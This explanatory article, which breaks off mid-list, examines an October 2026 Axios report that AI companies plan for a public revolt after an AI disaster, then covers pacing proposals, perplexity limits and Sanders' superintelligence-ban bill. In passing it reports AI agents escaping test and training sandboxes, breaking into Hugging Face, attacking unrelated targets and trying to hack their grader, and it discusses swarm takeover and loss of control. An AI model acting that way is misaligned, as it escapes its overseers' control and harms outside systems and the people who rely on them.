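# AI companies' planning for a public revolt after an AI disaster, and Bernie Sanders' call for a pause (October 2026)

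## What was reported in October 2026, and on what evidence

On 9 October 2026 the American news site Axios published *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). It reported that senior executives at Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow if AI caused a catastrophe and both the public and politicians turned on the industry. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, soon responded that the companies were racing to build something they could not control, and he told Congress to pause the development of advanced AI.

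The rehearsals are scenario exercises, in which a team works through an imagined crisis and decides what it would do. Armed forces call them war games, and companies often call them tabletop exercises. The imagined crisis here involves frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and above all AI agents. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. PBS lists booking travel and reading email as everyday uses. In 2026 agents also made news for hacking, most prominently when OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Open-weight models also matter here. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it, so its maker cannot recall it or switch it off.

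### The claims and their sources

Curi's report is short and quotes no one by name. She attributed some statements to an OpenAI spokesperson, the security firm CrowdStrike, "many AI industry insiders" and one Democratic aide. She wrote the rest in her own voice or attributed it to groups such as "top AI planners". Reporters often write this way when they have promised sources confidentiality. This does not make the claims false, but readers cannot tell how many people were the source for a given sentence, or whether an executive said it or Curi inferred it.

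The central claim, that executives are privately rehearsing for a public revolt, has no stated source. OpenAI confirmed part of it. Its spokesperson said that the company runs preparedness exercises in which teams talk through a range of possible scenarios, that the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and that the exercises serve "to help us prepare for a variety of circumstances". In that statement, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that any exercise features a public revolt or that top executives take part. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi did not name the "other AI companies", so for every company except OpenAI the claim rests on her word and on people she did not identify.

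In her summary, the executives expect a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water. She attributed this view to "these officials" collectively. Her phrase "catastrophic AI event" links to the 24 February issue of Axios' newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). That issue, published more than seven months earlier, had already described a hypothetical attack of this kind, strong enough to shut hospitals, black out cities and disrupt core government systems.

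However, the report's descriptions of the event vary in scale. Besides the loss of power and water, Curi wrote of "significant real-world harm", a "major incident" and a "major event", without saying whether these are the same thing. A large theft from a single bank would arguably meet the loosest description but fall far short of the strictest. This ambiguity matters for any forecast that uses these terms.

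She named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and President Trump as the people who would take the blame, Trump because of his reluctance to regulate AI. She gave no source for this or for her next point, that the blaming would start whatever the cause. Both read as her own predictions of how an already wary public would react. The cause might be a swarm of agents breaking out of a company's internal test, which specialists call loss of control because no person directed the harm. Or someone might find unexpected ways to use a model already on the market, which they call misuse. For misuse, she cited CrowdStrike, which had described a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from South Korean bank customers and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. The case supports her point that one person can do a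 lot of damage, but stolen bank data is far less severe than a city losing its water.

Many companies rehearse crises, and the Pentagon has run war games for decades. The difference here, according to Curi, is that "many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable". She named none of them, and the article linked from the words "is inevitable" does not support the claim. That article, Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, contrasted Amodei's September warning that agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a large number of hijacked computers under common control) with the views of security specialists, several of whom rejected it. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify thought such a takeover nearly impossible, and Greg Notch of Expel, another security firm, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched".

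Other specialists told Sabin that swarms of agents could do serious damage without seizing the whole internet, so the article doesn't rule out the smaller event in the companies' scenarios. But its forecast comes from one executive, who spoke of what agents could do, and nobody in the article calls a major incident inevitable. The article is linked as proof of a widespread belief, but it reports a dispute.

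The expected date is somewhat better sourced. Curi wrote that many industry insiders had told Axios they believe a major event will come in the next six to 12 months, which is April to October 2027 counting from publication. Apart from OpenAI's statement, this is her only claim about the industry's thinking that she attributed to what people told Axios. She did not say how many insiders there were, where they work, or whether their jobs give them any special view of the risk. Amodei had used the same window in September, and Curi did not say whether the insiders reached it independently or were repeating the best-known forecast in their industry. OpenAI's statement does not contradict them, since a company can decline to treat a scenario as inevitable while many of its staff privately expect it.

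### What the planners expect from Washington

The political half of the report is more detailed. Curi wrote that "top AI planners" assume Democrats will "move fast to shut down AI" once they gain power in the midterm elections. She did not name these planners or say how many there were. She published 25 days before the 3 November elections, so Democratic control of Congress was still a forecast, although she treated it as settled in one sentence: "Even with Democrats in control of the House and Senate".

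Earlier Axios reporting only partly fits the assumption. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they backed Sanders' call for AI chief executives to stop building machines beyond human control. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that only one answered directly. It also described many Republicans and some Democrats as trying to prove their anti-AI credentials after a period of closeness to the industry, so pressure for restrictions could come from both parties. The planners' assumption seems to concern the aftermath of a catastrophe, and none of the kind they imagine had happened by then, although the Hugging Face break-in had. After the elections, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that top Democrats were demanding new restrictions on AI, though these would fall well short of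 a shutdown. The Democrats were reacting to later Axios reporting about safety alarms inside the leading companies.

Curi listed three obstacles the Democrats would face. The list appears directly below the sentence about the planners' assumption, and it is unclear whether it reflects the planners' reasoning or her own analysis.

One is Congress, which she described as ageing, out of touch with AI and liable to be out of its depth. She cited no lawmaker, aide or scholar in support. Another is the economy. She wrote that building data centres and other AI infrastructure is now so important that slowing it could badly hurt an already fragile economy. She cited no figures or economist for that claim, though it could be tested with figures.

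The remaining obstacle is that people have already downloaded open-weight models and can use them to do harm. A law can bind a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it is much harder to enforce against copies on private machines around the world. Curi wrote that "most cybersecurity pros" see AI itself as the only remedy, linking to an earlier Axios article but citing no survey.

On this obstacle, though, named people have given evidence elsewhere. Sabin reported that Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, has described several cases in which malicious users ran into Claude's safeguards and moved to open-source models. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told her that providers of commercial models can monitor activity and cut it off. Open models remove that control, he said, but attackers must still pay for computing power.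 In July, an issue of Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) listed the growing hacking ability of open-weight models among the trends making AI-assisted crime easier. This obstacle has the firmest support of the three, though the cost Lee described still limits attackers.

Curi described what the companies are doing in two sentences. Their planning includes red-teaming, in which people look for weak points in a system or a plan, and it "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress". She added that executives know regulation has no chance of passing at present, but want to shape the laws and policies that American leaders will adopt after a first catastrophe. She attributed this knowledge and motive to "company executives" in general. These are the most concrete details in her report, but they don't fit the headline well, because briefing legislators before a disaster is ordinary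 lobbying and a different activity from planning for the day after one.

The companies also expect political divisions, including among Democrats, whichever party controls Congress. Curi illustrated the range of opinion with proposals to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks) or pause advanced AI development, and with a milder bill requiring a kill switch, a way to shut down an advanced system in an emergency. As a counterpoint to the expectation of deadlock, she cited one unnamed Democratic aide, who recalled that the parties had worked together during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis.

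### What the report does not contain

Curi cited no memo, slide deck or minutes, and she named no planner. She did not say when any exercise took place, who attended, what the script was or what the participants decided. The word "revolt" appears to be hers, since no quoted insider uses it. In the article it mostly means lawmakers moving against the industry while an already wary public grows more hostile. The article mentions no protests, strikes or sabotage, and no measures against protesters, such as guards for company offices or surveillance of activists. A headline about companies that "plot" for a "public revolt" might lead readers to expect these.

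There is much better evidence that AI executives fear a backlash than that they rehearse for one. In March, several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they were nervous about an anti-AI wave strong enough to drive a "ban AI" movement heading into 2028 (*AI CEOs are scaring America*, 2026). Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* recounts a report in The Economist that industry leaders worried about an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident that would turn the public against the technology. In September, Fortune (2026), writing about popular opposition to data centres, cited Politico's reporting that some tech leaders privately feared a "lasting political crisis" stretching into 2028. Axios, The Economist and Politico thus all reported the same fear, each relying on private remarks.

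It would be surprising if companies with that worry did not plan for it. A month before the scoop, Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* (2026) urged every chief executive to plan for "wild scenarios", including a political movement to shut AI down. It is therefore easy to believe that the exercises took place, even though the sourcing is thin. Their content is less certain, because Curi's summary is the only account of it.

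### How the story spread

Axios published the report online at 5:30 a.m. Washington time on Friday 9 October, and Yahoo carried the same text. Other outlets picked it up within hours. The first was Political Wire, an American politics site, which posted *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) at 10:23. The post quotes two sentences from Axios and adds one sentence of opinion, saying that no amount of preparation would save the companies from a break-up once Americans linked AI with collapsing infrastructure.

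Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, published *Top AI Firms Planning for Response to Public Revolt* (2026) nine minutes later. The article retells the Axios report, leaves out OpenAI's reply, and adds background on earlier incidents with OpenAI's agents. It also wrongly attributes to Axios the claim that Trump had dismissed concerns about AI in order to keep America's lead over China. Curi mentioned only his reluctance to regulate, and she mentioned China only in connection with the South Korean thefts.

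That afternoon the American site Raw Story published *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), a fuller and more careful retelling. It includes OpenAI's reply and Anthropic's refusal to comment, and it adds Trump's call for "tremendous self-regulation" and the Hugging Face break-in as context. On 10 October the technology forum Slashdot posted excerpts as *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026), with a link to the Yahoo copy. The progressive news site Common Dreams published *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (2026) the same day, according to the date on the page, though some references give the 11th.

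At least half a dozen versions of the story were available that weekend, all based on one article. Political Wire, Sputnik, Raw Story and Slashdot added no reporting of their own on the planning, and Common Dreams added a politician's reaction. Someone who found several versions might have taken them for independent confirmation.

The retellings made the sourcing for two of Curi's predictions look firmer than it was. She had predicted, without attribution, that a first serious harm would turn the public further against the industry and the president. Raw Story wrote that executives "believe" the first part and "expect" the second. Curi had also written that a blame game would start whatever the cause, and both Raw Story and Sputnik reported this as the companies' own expectation. The executives may well think so, but Curi's original report does not establish it.

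The headlines differ in what they imply about motive. "Plot", which suggests a scheme, came from Axios's own headline but doesn't appear in the body of its report, where executives are "gaming out" scenarios. Political Wire kept "plot". Slashdot's "game out" and Raw Story's "war-gaming" are closer to the body, which compares this to Pentagon war games, though Raw Story's headline also presents "inevitable" as the general view of insiders. Common Dreams used the milder "weigh" and put "revolt" in quotation marks. Sputnik's "planning for response to public revolt" sounds the most neutral but changes the meaning most. It implies that the companies are preparing measures to take against or after an uprising, and Curi described no such measures.

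### Sanders' post

Common Dreams placed Sanders' reaction at the top of its article. "They're racing to build a technology they can't control and that threatens humanity," he wrote, and then, in capitals, "CONGRESS MUST PAUSE ADVANCED AI DEVELOPMENT NOW." Under the article's headline, "they" appears to mean the AI leaders weighing scenarios for a revolt, and the post appears to respond to the Axios report. If so, he wrote it between the early morning of 9 October, when Axios published, and about midday on the 10th, when Common Dreams published its article. Curi had not named him, but her word "banning", in the passage on the most heavy-handed Democratic proposals, links to an Axios article about his bill.

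On 3 September, Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed an earlier call for a pause, as reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His October post repeated the demand in response to the new Axios report and charged that executives cannot control their models. The report covers what executives fear and whom they are briefing, but offers little evidence about that charge. Sanders had other grounds for it. In the statement announcing the bill, his office quoted him as saying that company leaders publicly admit the technology "is escaping their control". Neither of the two sentences in the October post specifies how long the pause would last or which systems count as advanced.

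## The companies' case for preparing and briefing lawmakers

The companies have a respectable case for this planning, regardless of how well Curi sourced the account of it. Businesses whose failures can hurt many people usually rehearse for them. Banks practise for a collapse of their payment systems, and airlines practise for crashes. Even if executives at an AI company see only a modest chance that their product will help cut off a city's power, they should know beforehand who would shut down which model, who would call the government and what the company would tell the public.

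Briefing Congress needs more of a defence, because a company that does it is trying to influence the law. The usual argument is that legislators are slow in ordinary times and frantic after a disaster, so someone has to do the careful thinking beforehand. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writing in his own name, described an urgent effort to fix security flaws that frontier models had found in core parts of the internet. He expected one such emergency to follow another, with much of AI policy made "amid this clamor". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. But legislators have written both good and bad laws after disasters, so the argument also depends on what they would know at the time.

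The companies have a strong case for telling lawmakers what their models can do. As Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) pointed out, the leading companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead. Their warnings therefore often concern progress that voters and the government cannot observe. If a company kept this information to itself, Congress would have to learn the basics during an emergency. This argument gives much weaker support to companies that also want to propose the wording of the law.

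### How a scenario exercise runs

The best-documented model for such a rehearsal is "The Day After", a series of exercises with almost the same name as the one in Curi's headline. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with long ties to the armed forces, devised the series in the early 1990s, and the early exercises dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1995 RAND adapted the format to computer attacks for the Defense Department. *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996), by Roger Molander, Andrew Riddile and Peter Wilson, describes that version.

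The players were national security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries. They worked in small groups, each playing advisers who were preparing the president's senior team for an urgent meeting.

1. The organisers briefed the players on a crisis a few years in the future. The 1995 version was set in 2000, when a confrontation in the Persian Gulf came with computer attacks on the United States and its allies. Each group received a draft memo listing the decisions to make, argued over the options and settled its advice before time ran out.
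2. The organisers moved the clock forward to "the day after". The crisis had grown worse, and the groups had to advise again under the new conditions.
3. The players returned to the present, "the day before", and discussed what the government should do now to prevent such a crisis or limit the harm.

After the 1995 exercises, Molander and his co-authors recommended, among other things, that an office close to the president take charge of the problem and that the government assess how vulnerable the country's infrastructure was. The exercises thus produced a list of tasks to do before a crisis, as well as practice in managing one.

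The RAND format may explain why the "day after" planning that Curi described consists mainly of briefing Congress now. A team that has just imagined an angry and badly informed Congress would probably put "brief Congress" near the top of its list of preparations. This is a guess, because the AI companies appear to have published nothing from an exercise about a public revolt. RAND ran its exercises for the government and published the method, but a company that rehearses in private has its own interests to protect, and outsiders can't check which lessons it drew.

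The emergencies covered in the two companies' published policies are ones that engineers and security staff handle, not a hostile Congress. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, appeared in December 2023 and recommended safety drills at least once a year. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised procedures and exercises for incidents such as having to pause training, a security breach involving a model's trained parameters, or a severe flaw in the safeguards of a released model. Both companies have since revised these policies.

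### Amodei's plan to slow down

In the month before the Axios report, company leaders had begun to call publicly for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He also based his botnet warning on the break-in. He proposed "pacing", by which he meant improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and said explicitly that this does not mean halting training.

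Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The other steps depend on this one, because rivals and governments couldn't tell whether a company had slowed down without someone inside.

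Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. In the last step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify the other side's compliance.

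Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and called on governments to require it of other companies. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, pointed out that this did not mean Anthropic was pausing development or cutting back its own training runs. The commitment made a future slowdown easier to verify, but the slowdown itself still depended on other companies and governments.

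Altman replied within hours. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has an AI division, also responded favourably. Altman's reply is worth more than general approval like Musk's because it contains a specific promise that others can hold him to.

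In its version of the October story, Sputnik said that OpenAI had announced a slowdown in late August, but OpenAI's own account does not fit that date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running AI. Altman's reply to Amodei on 12 September mentioned discussions about pacing "in recent weeks" but no slowdown already under way. Sputnik's claim is therefore unconfirmed and may be a garbled reference to the September pause, although a pause after an incident is different from a lasting decision to develop AI more slowly.

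In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the most advanced development more broadly. Anyone judging the private briefings can now compare what Anthropic asks of Congress with what Amodei has proposed in public.

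### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

Amodei's plan mostly concerns the speed of progress. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable AI may become. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative but that people must keep control. The essay's two principles, as quoted in a commentary by Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

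OpenAI's reason for wanting limits on superintelligence applies even if safety research succeeds. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reported that the company argued people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match its makers' intentions, if it were far beyond human understanding. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. It also wanted the rules to be shared so that a cautious company would not fall behind.

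A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it in an essay on 22 November. Language models begin their training by learning to predict the next fragment of text. To score one, researchers give it text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is called the loss, and perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone:

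perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If these losses were calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross a first limit until their ability to monitor what AI does reached a set milestone.

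Perplexity captures gains in efficiency. The obvious alternative, a limit on the computing power used in training, would miss them, and companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. An employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

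On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, called the measure an excellent research tool and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he thought it was a poor basis for a limit. Each company tests on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one cannot be compared with 0.8 at the other, and a company could also game the score.

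Kaplan's main objection was that loss measures only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which teaches it much of what makes it useful for science and programming. The Rupture Brief uses Kaplan's figures to compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on loss would not distinguish between them, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan also warned that if companies could no longer improve the first stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

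Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much such a limit would still achieve. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubted that it would hold, particularly if a cap pushed all their effort into the later stages. The estimate supports Kaplan's view that the cap would leave a large gap, but halving the speed would still be far more than any company has promised to do alone.

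The larger weakness of OpenAI's proposal is political. As Constantin noted, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is too harsh if the companies later set specific ones. Until they do, the essay commits OpenAI to little that a regulator could enforce. Kaplan's emphasis on evaluators inside each company addresses one of these gaps.

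### The objection that the companies would write their own rules

Critics of the industry see this as regulatory capture, in which the rules for an industry, or the officials who apply them, come to serve the industry's interests. If Congress wanted a bill within weeks of a disaster, whoever had a finished draft would have a great advantage. A draft from Anthropic or OpenAI might demand audits and risk reports that a company with billions in revenue can easily afford and a start-up cannot. The companies could end up with fewer competitors because of a disaster that one of them had caused.

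Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown agreed then might preserve its lead. Warnings of danger can also benefit AI companies. Axios observed in March that when companies portray AI as immensely powerful, they reinforce the idea that only a few of them can build it safely, which helps them raise money.

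The campaign group Public Citizen made a similar charge about a letter that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed in August. The companies warned of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks and asked governments to pay for defences, including access to defensive AI for hospitals and water utilities. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused them of fighting to weaken or block safeguards while issuing such warnings. Common Dreams reported that the group's director of federal AI policy, JB Branch, told lawmakers to be deeply sceptical and argued that the plan would further enrich Silicon Valley. The companies do sell the kind of product they were asking governments to provide, though hospitals may still need it.

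The companies can answer that some of their proposals go against their own interests. Evaluators with the same access as employees might find things that embarrass the companies. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures showed competitors more clearly where it stood, and Mowshowitz, an independent writer who often criticises the AI companies, thanked OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage. Competitors can also check each other. Anthropic took less than two weeks to publish detailed objections to OpenAI's chosen measure, and few congressional aides could have written them.

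These replies show that the companies are not simply inventing rules to suit themselves, but they disagree only within a narrow range. OpenAI favours a score that it has tracked privately since at least 2019, and Anthropic favours evaluators of a kind it has already let in. Neither proposes a rule that would stop its training now. A legislator who heard only from them would learn a lot about how to slow AI development but might never hear a serious case for halting it. The danger of capture therefore depends less on whether the companies brief Congress than on who else does, and on whether the companies disclose their drafts. RAND's exercises included government officials, and RAND published its conclusions so that others could dispute them. AI companies could do the same with theirs.

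### The objection that they should stop

Many people have a simpler response to executives who warn of catastrophe, which Axios put as a question: "Then why are you racing to build it?" Nobody would praise an engineer for rehearsing the rescue while she continued to build a bridge she believed would probably collapse. Preparation could even make a disaster more likely, because a company with its political defences ready has less to lose from one and so a little less reason to prevent it.

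Amodei answered this in November. He considers stopping or pausing infeasible, and also undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing that, he wrote, "we would stop". He had argued in a September essay that time is more useful now than in 2023, when others first proposed a pause. Researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of that period, but they can learn much from today's, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That argument supports a pause as well as a slowdown, since researchers could go on studying existing models while nobody trained a stronger one.

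The argument about rivals is harder to dismiss. If one company stopped, other companies and open-weight models would still pose a danger, and the company would still need a plan for a disaster that somebody else caused. Many employees also seem to want a collective answer. In July more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But OpenAI's pause in September shows that one company can stop for a time on its own. OpenAI said it did so "at a real competitive cost", and it was still among the leaders afterwards.

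On 24 November, concerns among AI company employees cast doubt on Amodei's confidence that people can build AI safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can ...* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the sources described models that were difficult and in some cases impossible to contain or control even in internal tests, and that researchers had found no reliable technical solution. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger models.

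Two dozen sources are many for a news report, but they do not amount to a survey of the thousands who work at these companies. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic noted that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said that it might slow down or hold back. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates Anthropic's point about internal models, because it began with agents in an internal test. Withholding a model would protect the public from misuse by customers but would do little about a model that escapes during testing.

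The report makes Amodei's promise to stop harder to rely on, though it does not prove that executives share these doubts. The promise depends on what Anthropic believes, and people who work with the models there already disagree. Embedded evaluators could help if they were allowed to publish their own judgement of whether a model is under control. Otherwise the decision to stop would rest with executives who have a lot of money at stake in continuing.

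## Sanders' case for a pause

On 10 August, two months before Sanders' October post, Axios published a letter in which he asked Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to pause AI development. Stanciuc observed in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) that he was asking them to keep an existing commitment rather than accept a new principle. All three companies had publicly committed to stop or slow down if their systems became too risky to control, and Sanders told them to "stand by your words". He wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not. Earlier in the year he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, whereas the letter targeted the models themselves.

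The week before the letter, OpenAI had slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. It released the model on 3 September, the same day Sanders announced a bill with Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that lawmakers in Britain were also seeking a ban.

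Sanders then invited senators from both parties to a private briefing on 16 September, Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In his invitation, Sanders cited a widely read post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had also worked at OpenAI. Coxon thought that neither company took the dangers seriously and that a pause could be a solution.

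The October post came next, and on 1 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reported that by then he was also suggesting that recent outages, which had disrupted banks, air travel and email, might be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns" in essential services. The Trump administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. They are weak evidence for his case until someone shows that AI contributed to them, but most of his case does not depend on them.

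### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It combines two permanent prohibitions with a temporary pause.

One of the bill's prohibitions covers superintelligence itself. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a superintelligent system as one that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary that Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, also covered systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Brockman had said that Astra might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI as capable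 as a person, so the earlier wording might have banned that product on the day the sponsors announced their bill.

Neither test covers whether people can control the system. In his speeches and posts, Sanders describes superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". The bill would outlaw a system smarter than any human even if it reliably obeyed its operators. The sponsors could defend this with OpenAI's November argument that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might escape human control. But that argument is a prediction about future systems, and the escapes of 2026 are weak evidence for it.

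The other prohibition covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which quotes the bill closely, it lists six such traits. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them, whether for customers or only inside the company. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

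The pause applies to "advanced AI", which the sponsors define by a threshold of 10^25 computing operations used in training. A leading AI chip of the early 2020s could perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, but 10,000 of them could reach it in 12 days. Every company at the frontier can therefore easily exceed the threshold, while most university laboratories and small firms cannot come near it. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and he expressed hope for medical breakthroughs.

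The pause would begin at once and have no fixed end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by appointing people who would write lenient rules. But the companies would have a strong reason to want the department working quickly, which is unusual for an industry facing a new regulator.

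Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

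People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under the sponsors' September summary, companies would face the "corporate death penalty", an informal term for dissolving a company or taking away its right to operate. The department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, and the summary also mentioned export controls and coordination with allies.

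The Senate bill is S. 5493. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' victory in the midterms improves its chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win.

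### The argument and its premises

Sanders set out his reasoning most fully in an essay on the day he announced the bill. The core of the essay, *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), is a short argument, which he has since repeated with small changes:

1. The people who run the major AI companies admit that they are losing control of a very dangerous technology.
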